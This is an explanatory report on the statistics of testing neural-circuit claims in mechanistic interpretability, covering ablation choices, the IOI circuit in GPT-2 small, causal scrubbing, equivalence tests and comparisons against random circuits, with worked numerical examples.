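# Statistical validity of resampling-based tests of neural circuit hypotheses

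## Background: ablation experiments and hypothesis tests

Mechanistic interpretability attempts to reverse-engineer what artificial neural networks compute. In this field, a circuit is a small part of a trained network that researchers claim carries out one particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. To check such a claim, researchers overwrite some of the network's internal values, let the rest of the computation run, and measure how much of the behaviour survives. They often take the new values from the network's runs on other, randomly chosen inputs, which makes the check a resampling method in the statistical sense. Whether the measurements support the claim is a statistical question, so discussing it requires terms from both statistics and interpretability.

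### Transformers and circuits

Most of the circuits in this report come from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability for that token.

The network keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

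Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of the information there, and adds a transformed version of it to the stream. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their outputs independently, so a researcher can alter one without changing the others in that layer. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers follow the attention layers and process each position separately. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

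A network's activations are the intermediate numbers and vectors it computes. A component is any part that a researcher can alter on its own, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. The network can be represented as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge wherever a later component takes an earlier one's output as input. A circuit is a subgraph together with the claim that it performs the task being studied. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. They add that this definition depends on method, so the circuit may change if the graph is constructed or performance is scored differently.

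### An example: indirect object identification

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one for indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They generated the prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and items. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and the model favoured the right name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scores the task more strictly and reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model.

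A person could solve the task by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and answering with the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the 144 heads do roughly this. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", signal that the name has already occurred. S-inhibition heads pass the signal to the end of the prompt, where it reduces the name mover heads' attention to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two further classes, previous token heads and induction heads, provide another way to detect the duplicate. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers do little until something disables the regular ones.

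The claim concerns only attention heads. The researchers left the MLP layers running as normal. When they instead knocked out every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

### One ablation run

Ablation means replacing a component's activation with a value that lacks the information it normally carries, then rerunning the rest of the network. Take head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), one of the claimed name movers. A single run goes like this:

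1. Run the network on the Mary-and-John prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a second prompt from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", and save the output of head 9.9 at the last position.
3. Run the first prompt again, and when the computation reaches head 9.9, overwrite its output with the saved one.
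4. Let all later components compute as usual from the altered stream, and read off the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" again.
5. Repeat with many prompts and average the change.

The recomputation in step 4 matters because other heads can compensate for the ablated ones. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the backup heads took over the copying, so the logit difference fell by only 5%.

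The tester has to choose what to write in at step 3. The common options are:

- Zero ablation: a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation: the component's average activation over a reference set of prompts.
- Resample ablation: the component's activation on another input drawn at random.
- Paired counterfactual: its activation on a prompt that matches the current one except in the property under study.

Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average activation as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing activations gave noisy results, and instead used mean activations over prompts with three different names (the ABC distribution). Averaging over these prompts removes what varies among them (which name a head is passing on) and keeps what is constant (that it is passing on a name).

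*The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that mean and resample ablation differ considerably. Mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many separately inserted samples. Suppose an activation is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and a later component uses its square. Mean ablation inserts 0, so the square is 0, which never happens when the model runs normally. Under resampling, the square is always 1. A resampled value may come from any input (marginal resampling) or only from inputs that share a stated property with the current one (conditional resampling).

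When an activation patching experiment uses paired prompts, the choice of pair determines what it can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the original sentence locates those that deal with the language and may leave factual recall unaffected.

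### Is the circuit needed, and is it enough?

A tester with a candidate circuit can ablate the circuit itself and see whether the behaviour breaks, which bears on whether the circuit is needed. Or the tester can ablate everything else and see whether the behaviour survives, which bears on whether the circuit is enough. The second experiment yields faithfulness: how closely the network's behaviour is preserved when everything outside the circuit is ablated. For IOI the usual score is

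100 × (mean logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated) / (mean logit difference of the full network).

Wang and colleagues reported 87%, a shortfall of 0.46 from the full model's 3.56.

Both experiments also have a mirror image, in which the tester starts from a prompt without the relevant information and puts the informative activations back. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out the four combinations, given here for IOI:

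| Prompt the network runs on | What the tester overwrites | Result if the claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | the circuit, with ABC activations | the logit difference collapses |
| IOI | everything else, with ABC activations | the logit difference survives |
| ABC | the circuit, with IOI activations | the logit difference appears |
| ABC | everything else, with IOI activations | the logit difference stays absent |

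The middle two rows both compare the altered network with the full one, but they are not interchangeable. Miller and colleagues point out that when the tester inserts IOI activations into the circuit's components during an ABC run, the information can also leave through connections outside the circuit.

A component of a network can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. If two identical mechanisms run in parallel and either can produce the answer, each is sufficient, since the behaviour survives when everything else is removed, but neither is necessary. If the answer requires two parts together, each is necessary but not sufficient. Testing only one of these properties can therefore lead a researcher to reject a component that contributes to the behaviour, or to accept half a mechanism as the whole. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis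 in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tests the two properties separately, based on the criteria that a circuit should do the task as well as the full model and that the model should fail at it without the circuit. Causal scrubbing, a stricter method, also resamples activations inside the circuit wherever the hypothesis implies that the change should not matter.

### The parts of a hypothesis test

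Whether 87% is a high score depends on how it compares with the score of a random set of heads of the same size, which might be 20% or 85%. A hypothesis test makes that comparison.

The null hypothesis is the statement that the tester assumes and tries to refute, for instance that the candidate circuit is no more faithful than most random circuits of its size. The test statistic is a number computed from the data, usually chosen so that large values are evidence against the null hypothesis. Its null distribution is its distribution if the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions, of a statistic at least as large as the observed one. The tester fixes the level α, commonly 0.05, in advance and rejects the null hypothesis only when p is at most α, which keeps the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis at or below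 α.

Power is the probability of rejecting the null when a particular alternative is true, so it always refers to an effect of a stated size. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits extracted from prompts with common or rare tokens work better on prompts of their own kind. They found no reliable evidence of such an advantage, but they reported that their test had 80% power only for accuracy advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

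*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misinterpretations of p-values and related quantities. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, and a large p-value is not evidence that the null is true. More generally, and importantly for circuit research, the paper points out that the calculation assumes the whole statistical model, including that nobody picked the result for presentation because its p-value was small. A tiny p-value can therefore mean that the null is false or that another assumption is false.

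### A permutation test on eight numbers

In a permutation test the tester gets the comparison from the data, by rearranging them. IOI prompts come in two orders: "Mary and John … John" (ABBA, with the answer "Mary" as the last A) and "John and Mary … John" (BABA). Miller and colleagues found that the circuit recovers more of the logit difference on BABA prompts. Suppose a tester wants to check this, draws four prompts of each order at random, and gets these invented percentages:

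- BABA: 106, 98, 94, 86 (mean 96)
- ABBA: 90, 81, 78, 71 (mean 80)

The null hypothesis is that scores have the same distribution under both orders. The statistic is the BABA mean minus the ABBA mean, here 16. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight scores are labelled BABA. Because the eight scores always total 704, a larger BABA sum means a larger difference, so we can compare sums instead of means. The observed sum is 384. Only one labelling gives a larger sum, 106 + 98 + 94 + 90 = 388, for a difference of 18. The next largest sum below 384 is 380, for a difference of 14. So 2 of the 70 labellings, including the observed one, give a difference of 16 or more, and p = 2/70, or about 0.029.

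That result holds if the tester decided beforehand to look only for higher BABA scores. A tester who would have counted a gap in either direction as a finding must also include the two mirror-image labellings. The p-value is then 4/70, about 0.057, and the test does not reject at 0.05.

Dividing by 70 treats all the labellings as equally probable, which is justified if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Eight independent scores from one distribution are exchangeable, so if the null is true, any four of them were as likely as any other four to be the BABA scores. If all the BABA prompts had come from one sentence template and all the ABBA prompts from another, a difference between the templates could produce the gap even if word order had no effect, and 2/70 would be wrong. It would also generally be wrong for the weaker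 null hypothesis that the two means are equal, because scores might vary more under one word order than the other.

When the required invariance holds, the test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Hemerik and Goeman (2018), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that the probability of a false rejection is then at most α. It can be lower than α because the number of labellings is finite. With 70 labellings and no ties at the cut-off, a test at the 0.05 level rejects when the observed difference is among the three largest, so its false rejection rate is 3/70, or 4.3%. The p-value in this case cannot be below 1/70.

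A study of GPT-2 small may involve 144 tests, one for each attention head. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection among all the tests. It is 40% for ten independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 0.05 level, by the formula in *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research*. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of rejections that are false, and *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* recommends controlling it when the aim is to pick candidates for a stricter follow-up.

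### What is random when the network is not

In the example the chance came from the draw of the prompts. It could not have come from the network. Once training is over, the same prompt with the same replacement gives the same logits every time, apart from rounding in the hardware, and a thousand repetitions add no evidence. Even the null hypothesis that ablating a head changes nothing needs no statistics, since one prompt on which the logits move refutes it. Before a p-value can mean anything, the tester has to say what could have come out differently. There are four main candidates:

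- The prompts. The tester treats them as a sample from a larger population, such as all the sentences that the 15 templates can produce, and the conclusion extends to that population. The variation is large: Miller and colleagues found that the percentage recovered differed widely from one IOI prompt to the next, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.
- The replacement draws. With the prompt held fixed, a different source for the resampled activation gives a different result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces the variance of a component's importance score to both the sampled inputs and the sampled perturbations, and notes that researchers seldom report how uncertain a discovered circuit is.
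- The comparison circuits. Shi and colleagues draw random circuits from the same network and count how often the candidate is more faithful. The chance here lies entirely in the tester's own sampling procedure, and the result concerns the candidate's rank among the circuits that this procedure generates.
- The training seeds. Training the same architecture again from a different random start gives a different network. A claim about how such networks generally solve the task needs several of them, and a study of the released GPT-2 small has one.

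The choice also determines the sample size. A tester who runs 20 prompts with 500 replacement draws each has 10,000 logit differences, but the sample size for a claim about IOI prompts in general is still 20.

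## Stating a circuit claim so that an ablation can refute it

Besides settling what is random, a tester has to decide which side of the test the circuit claim goes on.

A tester can make the claim the null hypothesis, work out what behaviour an ablation should leave unchanged if the claim is true, and reject the claim if the ablation changes that behaviour. For example, if the heads outside the IOI circuit contribute nothing, resampling them should not change the mean logit difference. The equivalence and independence tests of Shi and colleagues, described in the next section, also start by assuming the claim is true.

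The other option is to make the claim the alternative hypothesis. The tester picks a null hypothesis that contradicts the claim, so rejecting the null supports the claim. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) does this for single heads in GPT-2 small. Under its criterion, zeroing a head supports a causal claim only if it does more damage than zeroing matched control heads, on data not used to select the head.

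When the claim is the null hypothesis, the easiest way to keep it from being rejected is to collect little data. Suppose that an ablation lowers the mean logit difference by 0.25, and that the drop has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. With 20 prompts, a two-sided t-test at the 0.05 level detects the drop only about one time in five, and the rest of the time the tester can report that the circuit passed. An insensitive measure has the same effect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* includes a task on which the model's accuracy is already at its floor, so ablating a head cannot lower it further.

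A very large sample causes the opposite problem, because few circuit claims are exactly true. If the real drop is 0.02, or 0.6% of the full model's 3.56, a test on 100,000 prompts will reject the claim almost every time. The rejection is correct, since the null hypothesis was a drop of zero, but whoever proposed the circuit probably didn't mean that the drop was exactly zero.

When the circuit claim is the alternative hypothesis, testers no longer benefit from using small samples. However, rejecting the null supports only the alternative they wrote down. If ablating a head does more damage than ablating the controls, the head matters for the task, but it might do something other than copying names.

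### Causal scrubbing

A typical ablation study checks one or two consequences of a circuit claim. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) describes a procedure for checking as many as possible in one run. The claim is the null hypothesis. If it is true, none of the procedure's activation replacements should affect how well the network performs.

Miller and colleagues give the example of a node that supposedly detects whether the input is even. If that is all it does, replacing its activation on one even input with its activation on any other even input should leave the output unchanged.

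The researcher first writes the claim down as a hypothesis with three parts:

- G, a graph of the network's computation. It has to give the same output as the network on every input in the dataset, and it normally includes the calculation of the loss (a measure of how bad the predictions are).
- I, a graph of the interpretation, whose nodes compute properties that people can understand, such as whether two tokens match.
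- c, a correspondence that pairs each node of I with a different node of G. Wherever I has an edge, G must have the matching one.

The correspondence fixes which activation represents which property, but leaves open how the activation encodes it.

A hypothesis of this form allows two kinds of replacement. If an activation in G has a counterpart in I, the tester can replace it with its value on any input that has the same property. If it has no counterpart, the hypothesis treats it as unimportant, and its value on any input will do. The algorithm makes these replacements recursively, working back from the output:

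1. Draw a reference input at random and start at the output node.
2. For each important parent of the current node, draw a new input that agrees with the reference on the property that the parent represents. Make this input the reference for that parent and repeat the procedure from there.
3. For the unimportant parents of the node, draw one input from the whole dataset and use their activations on it.
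4. Compute the node from the activations obtained in this way. At an input node, use the current reference itself.
5. Repeat with many starting inputs and average the losses. The average is the scrubbed loss.

Each branch uses separately drawn inputs, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which restates the method formally, notes that the method intervenes on every connection in the network. This takes a lot of computation because the number of paths through a branching graph can grow exponentially. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) presents an algorithm that searches for circuits by testing many small scrubbing hypotheses. The algorithm limits computation by considering only whether a path matters, without specifying what information the path carries.

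The usual summary is the share of the loss recovered:

100 × (scrubbed loss − randomised loss) / (original loss − randomised loss)

The randomised loss is the network's loss after the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs. A result of 100% means the scrubbed network performs as well as the original. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues warn in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* against reading the percentage as a true fraction, since it can exceed 100% or fall below zero.

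### A head that supposedly detects matching tokens

A toy network reads two tokens, each A, B or C, and should output a score of 2 if they match and 0 if they do not. All nine pairs are equally common. The score is the sum of one term from an attention head and one from a direct path. A researcher claims that the head's term depends only on whether the tokens match, and the direct path's term only on the first token.

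The claim about the head is wrong. The head outputs 2 for a match and 0 otherwise, minus 1 whenever the first token is C. The direct path adds the 1 back in those cases, so the network always gives the right score.

Suppose the reference input is CC. For the head, the tester draws a donor from the matching pairs AA, BB and CC, and gets AA. For the direct path, the donor must begin with C, and the tester gets CB. The head now contributes 2 and the direct path 1, so the score is 3 instead of 2. Over all possible draws, the results are:

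| Reference begins with C | Head's donor begins with C | Probability | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 4/9 | 0 |
| no | yes | 2/9 | −1 |
| yes | no | 2/9 | +1 |
| yes | yes | 1/9 | 0 |

If the loss is the squared error, the original loss is 0 and the scrubbed loss is 4/9, or about 0.44. After shuffling, the score and the answer differ with probability 4/9. When they differ, the squared error is 4, so the randomised loss is 16/9, or about 1.78. The fraction of the loss recovered is therefore (0.44 − 1.78) / (0 − 1.78), or 75%.

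The researcher can now revise the claim to state that the head depends on whether the tokens match and on whether the first one is C. Donors must then agree with the reference on both properties. No replacement changes the score, so the revised claim recovers 100%.

### Strict claims and claims about averages

Because the network is deterministic, a single swap was enough to refute the first claim, and the tester did not need the 75%. If the head passed on only whether the tokens match, moving its output from AA to CC would have left the score at 2, but the score rose to 3. The researcher's remaining defence is that the swap created a combination of activations that the network never produces on its own, which a later section discusses.

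Unchanged outputs prove a strict claim only if the tester tries every permitted swap, which is possible with nine inputs but not with English text.

In real language models, strict claims nearly always fail, and researchers usually want to know whether a claim is close enough to the truth. Redwood Research acknowledges an inconsistency here: causal scrubbing permits a swap only if two inputs agree exactly on the property, yet its users accept hypotheses that lose some performance. A tester who wants to allow for some inaccuracy should put it into the claim, since the wording determines what would count against it:

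| Claim | What refutes it |
|---|---|
| The swap never changes the logit difference | One prompt on which it changes |
| The swap changes the mean logit difference by at most 0.25 | A confidence interval for the mean change that lies entirely outside ±0.25 |
| The swap changes the predicted name on at most 1% of prompts | A confidence interval for the rate that lies entirely above 1% |

Only the last two claims need statistics, because they are about a population of prompts.

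### What counts as a good score?

Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The first claim was that three heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has as many open as closed ones, and the third checks that the nesting depth never goes negative. Two further claims specified how the heads compute this. The first claim recovered 88% of the loss when combined with one of these, 84% with the other, and 72% with both. The score fell because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements. The most specific version mixed up to 51 inputs in one run.

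The team also studied induction in a two-layer attention-only model, where the model tends to predict B after A if "A B" occurred earlier in the text. A simple account of the heads responsible recovered only 35%, which showed that it left out a great deal. The researchers then let the attention pattern depend on three consecutive tokens, allowed information through some additional paths, and treated three first-layer heads separately, which raised the score to 86%.

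It is harder to say whether 86% is good. A few months later, one of the developers commented on Redwood Research's post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." They suggested judging an explanation by whether it helps with some further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. For example, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) found that a head in a transformer with mostly zero weights measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging an open-bracket signal over the preceding text. If so, a longer list should dilute the signal, and the full model did close longer lists incorrectly. Because that prediction could easily have failed, its success is better evidence than another high recovery score.

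A threshold set in advance also makes a score easier to interpret. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) lists three requirements for a falsifiable claim of this kind: a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions, and clear criteria for success or failure. It concludes that many current interpretations do not meet them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for fixing numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a researcher whose claim misses the threshold cannot quietly replace it with a weaker one.

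The pass mark also has to be independent of the search for the circuit. Gao and colleagues prune their models to the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15. Because they prune to that target, reaching it on the same data doesn't test the circuit.

### Testing whether a change is small enough

The null hypothesis of an ordinary t-test is that the mean change is zero. To show that the change is small, the tester needs an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the change is too large.

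Suppose the tester decides beforehand to tolerate a change of up to δ = 0.25 in the mean logit difference, about 7% of the full model's 3.56. Let μ be the true mean change, d the average change in the sample and SE its standard error. The procedure consists of two one-sided tests, abbreviated TOST:

- To reject μ ≤ −δ, compute t = (d + δ) / SE, which must be large and positive.
- To reject μ ≥ +δ, compute t = (d − δ) / SE, which must be large and negative.

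The tester declares equivalence only if both tests reject at the 0.05 level, and reports the larger p-value. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval for μ must lie entirely between −δ and +δ. Running two tests requires no correction, because if the true change is too large, at least one of the two null hypotheses is true. Declaring equivalence would then require rejecting a true null hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time.

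Suppose that 400 independent prompts show an average change of −0.12 with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 1/√400 = 0.05. The first t is (−0.12 + 0.25) / 0.05 = 2.6, with a p-value of about 0.005, and the second is −7.4, with a much smaller one. The tester can conclude that the change is within the tolerance. With the same average and standard deviation but other sample sizes, the results would be:

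| Prompts | 90% interval for the mean change | p for "no change" | p for "a change of 0.25 or more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.46 to 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 400 | −0.20 to −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | −0.14 to −0.10 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

With 25 prompts, the tester can't rule out either a zero change or an excessive one, and should call the result inconclusive. The tester can rule out both with 400 or more prompts, and conclude that the ablation has an effect but a tolerable one.

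A circuit is unfaithful if it scores either well below or well above the full model. One that scores well above it may have left out parts that work against the right answer, as the negative name movers do in the IOI task.

Whether the claim passes depends on the tolerance. With δ = 0.2, it would narrowly fail on the 400 prompts above (p = 0.055). *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives a real example, comparing language models that differ in how they route tokens to specialised sub-networks. Of 10 pairs of models, 5 counted as equivalent at a tolerance of 0.02 in the loss, and all 10 did at 0.03. The paper also compared the best of these models with one that had a different type of router. Their losses differed by 0.033, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041, so that pair fails at 0.03 but would pass at 0.05, the widest tolerance in the paper.

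So the tolerance needs a justification that does not come from the result. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared two methods of reading information from a network's activations, using a margin of 0.03, which was twice an empirical tolerance of 0.015. The comparison averaged over training seeds within each of ten models, so the sample size was 10. For a circuit, the tester might base the tolerance on the variation between equally good sets of prompts, or on the smallest change that would affect a practical decision. The IOI circuit's shortfall of 0.46 is within a tolerance of 0.5 but not one of 0.25, so a tester who chooses between them after seeing the shortfall can decide whether the circuit passes.

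A tolerance on the mean still allows large changes on individual prompts to offset each other. To rule that out, the tester can limit the mean absolute change or the proportion of prompts with any change. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach. It describes the network and its interpretation as programs with the same number of steps, and requires them to agree with probability at least 1 − ε on a random input. The requirement applies to the internal states after each step, and to the final output when a step of the interpretation replaces the corresponding step of the network.

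Each input either violates a requirement or does not, so the number of violations follows a binomial distribution. Palumbo and colleagues use the standard Clopper-Pearson interval for the violation rate. If a tester finds no violations among 299 randomly drawn prompts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on that rate is just under 1%. With 100 prompts, it is about 3%.

Palumbo and colleagues require agreement for whole sequences of steps as well as for single steps, because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole interpretation may be wrong on as many as 10%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), covered in a later section, deals with intervals for testers who check results repeatedly as data come in.

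### Known failures of causal scrubbing

A false hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing if its errors cancel out. In the toy network, the wrong claim produced errors of +1 and −1 equally often, so the scrubbed and original averages would have been identical if the tester had measured the mean score instead of the squared error. Unless the network has zero loss on every input, the average loss can hide errors in the same way, because replacements may improve some outputs while worsening others. Comparing the scrubbed and original outputs on each input reveals these errors.

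Chan and colleagues prefer to compare averages. They argue that matching the full distribution of outputs would require researchers to explain noise, including the uninteresting behaviour of an untrained network. They add that even a perfect match in outputs would not prove the claims about the internals. This is a fair defence when a researcher wants to explain an average loss, but not when the researcher claims to know how the network handles each prompt.

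Redwood Research describes two other ways for errors to cancel. A hypothesis may omit components that inhibit a mechanism, and so overstate how much the mechanism contributes to performance. Or it may treat two correlated activations as independent. If each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, their sum has variance 3, but resampling them separately reduces this to 2. When the variation is harmful interference, reducing it makes the scrubbed network perform better than it should.

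The developers reply that such hypotheses are not specific enough, and that any explanation remains open to later refutation. They propose letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis where it would change the scrubbed behaviour most. An omitted inhibitory component would then count against the hypothesis only if the adversary found it.

A second failure is that causal scrubbing can fail to distinguish extensionally equivalent hypotheses, which give the same outputs for the same inputs but compute them differently. Palumbo and colleagues analyse a model that takes two positive numbers, computes their reciprocals and works from those. A rival interpretation leaves out the reciprocals and works from the numbers directly. To test the rival, causal scrubbing replaces the activation 1/x with its value on another input that has the same x. This leaves the activation unchanged, so both interpretations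 get a perfect score. For the same reason, the method cannot tell apart two properties that always occur together in the dataset.

Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research concede that the method tests only whether an activation distinguishes the same groups of inputs as the hypothesized property does, and that it will not rule out every incorrect hypothesis. They also let researchers rewrite the network's graph as any other graph with the same outputs, which they call one of the method's biggest theoretical problems.

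Palumbo and colleagues partly solve this problem by requiring explicit functions that translate between activations and properties. If these functions must be linear, the rival interpretation fails, because no straight line passes through more than two points of the curve y = 1/x. Without that restriction, the rival interpretation passes, but readers can see the reciprocal in the translation function.

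The third failure arises when no other input has the required property. If a researcher claims that the toy head depends on the exact pair of tokens, the only eligible donor for AA is AA itself. The tester then replaces each of the head's activations with an identical one, so the claim recovers 100% whatever the head computes. In a more realistic example from Redwood Research, probably only one text on the web has a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at positions 13, 46 and 234.

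The developers suggest generating suitable inputs instead of searching the dataset for them. Inputs seldom agree exactly on a continuous property, so the developers have also experimented with a generalised version in which the hypothesis specifies a probability for each swap. This would allow swaps between inputs that nearly agree, but they had not settled some conceptual questions, such as how to combine two hypotheses. Until such methods are available, a tester can report how many eligible donors each node had, because a node with only one eligible donor was not tested.

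## Testing a circuit against random circuits

Shi and colleagues developed the first formal set of hypothesis tests for circuits. They derived five tests from three properties that a circuit should ideally have: it does the task as well as the full model, the model cannot do the task without it, and it has no superfluous connections. They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature.

They ablate edges instead of whole components, usually with activations from a paired counterfactual prompt. To knock out the circuit, they ablate its edges and leave the rest, called the complement, unchanged. Unlike the percentage used for IOI, their faithfulness measure is the average distance between the altered network's task score and the full model's, so a lower number means a more faithful circuit.

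| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | Comparison | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs | How far the observed share is from 50% | The full model | The circuit and the model do not perform equally well |
| Independence | The complement's scores are independent of the full model's | A measure of dependence between the two sets of scores | The same scores, shuffled among the inputs | Some task information survives without the circuit |
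| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, in over 90% of comparisons | Share of irrelevant edges whose effect is smaller | Edges added to the circuit at random | The edge is unnecessary |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits that are less faithful | Random circuits | The circuit is more faithful than over 90% of random circuits |
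| Partial necessity | Knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out at most 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits that do less damage | Random circuits from the whole model or from the complement | The circuit matters more than over 90% of random circuits |

The percentages are the settings that Shi and colleagues chose, and a tester can change them.

In the equivalence, independence and minimality tests, the circuit claim is the null hypothesis, so a circuit passes if the tester fails to reject it. Shi and colleagues call these tests idealized, because few real circuits should meet them exactly. In the sufficiency and partial necessity tests, the claim is the alternative hypothesis, so a circuit passes only if the tester rejects the null.

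### Equivalence and independence

In the equivalence test, the tester counts the inputs on which the circuit scores higher than the full model. If the two are equally good, this should happen about half the time. The p-value comes from a binomial distribution whose success probability is set at the edge of the tolerated range. Despite the test's name, its null hypothesis is equivalence, whereas the two one-sided tests in the previous section take a large difference as the null.

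Counting wins also ignores the size of the differences in score. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 3 above it on half the prompts and 3 below it on the other half passes. An exact copy of the model ties with it on every prompt, so its share of wins is 0%, far outside the tolerated range. Two of the six circuits are exact copies, and Shi and colleagues counted them as passing because a test based on wins cannot handle ties.

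If the circuit performs the whole task, the complement's score on a prompt should carry no information about the full model's score. The independence test measures the dependence between the two lists of scores with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which also detects non-linear relationships. Shuffling the model's scores among the prompts shows how large the HSIC gets by chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a larger HSIC than the original pairing.

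The complement can do the task well even when independence holds. For example, if the complement produced a logit difference of exactly 3 on every prompt, it would do the task well, but its score would be independent of everything because it is constant. The test can also reject independence for reasons unrelated to the mechanism, such as longer sentences lowering both scores.

### Inflated circuits

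To decide whether an edge is unnecessary, a tester needs to know how much effect an unnecessary edge typically has. Nobody knows in advance which edges of the circuit are unnecessary, so Shi and colleagues add some that probably are:

1. Add a random path from input to output to the candidate circuit, with at least one new edge. The result is an inflated circuit.
2. Pick one of the new edges at random, remove it, and record the average absolute change in the score.
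3. Repeat this 1,000 times, or 10,000 times for the circuits in GPT-2 small.
4. Remove the edge under test from the original circuit and count how many of the recorded changes its effect exceeds.

With 1,000 added edges, a necessary edge should have a larger effect than about 900 or more of them. An edge with a larger effect than only 850 of these supposedly irrelevant edges still counts as unnecessary, even after a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested. The reverse problem arises when the added edges have almost no effect, because an edge with a tiny effect can then exceed them all and count as necessary.

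The method assumes that the added paths do nothing useful. If the candidate circuit is missing something the task depends on, some added paths will supply it. The edges in those paths then have real effects, and necessary edges of the candidate may look unnecessary by comparison.

Testing edges one at a time also cannot show that a circuit is as small as possible. If two edges cancel each other out, removing either changes the score, so both look necessary, but removing both may change nothing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) therefore distinguishes several grades of minimality. The weakest requires that removing at least one component breaks the circuit. A stricter grade requires this of every component, and the strictest, cardinal minimality, requires that no smaller circuit be faithful. Checking whether fewer of the circuit's edges would suffice means trying subsets of them,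 which is feasible only for tiny circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) did this for 19 circuits with at most 13 edges, which took 5,952 runs with different edges switched off.

### Beating 96 out of 100 random circuits

To test sufficiency and partial necessity, Shi and colleagues generate random circuits from random walks. Each walk starts at the token embeddings and moves from component to component until it reaches the logits. Starting with an empty circuit, they add the paths from these walks one at a time until the circuit has at least k edges. They vary k and draw 100 random circuits for each comparison.

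Suppose the candidate is more faithful than exactly 90% of the circuits this procedure can generate. The number it beats in a sample of 100 then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 3. The probability of beating at least 95 is 0.058, and the probability of beating at least 96 is 0.024. A test at the 0.05 level therefore rejects the null hypothesis only if the candidate beats at least 96.

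A good candidate can fail this test. One that is better than 95% of random circuits will beat 96 or more of 100 only 44% of the time, while one that is better than 99% almost always will. With fewer draws, the test may be unable to reject the null hypothesis even if the candidate beats every random circuit drawn. Beating all 28 gives a p-value of 0.9²⁸, or 0.052, which is above 0.05, so a tester who requires the candidate to be better than 90% of random circuits needs at least 29 draws.

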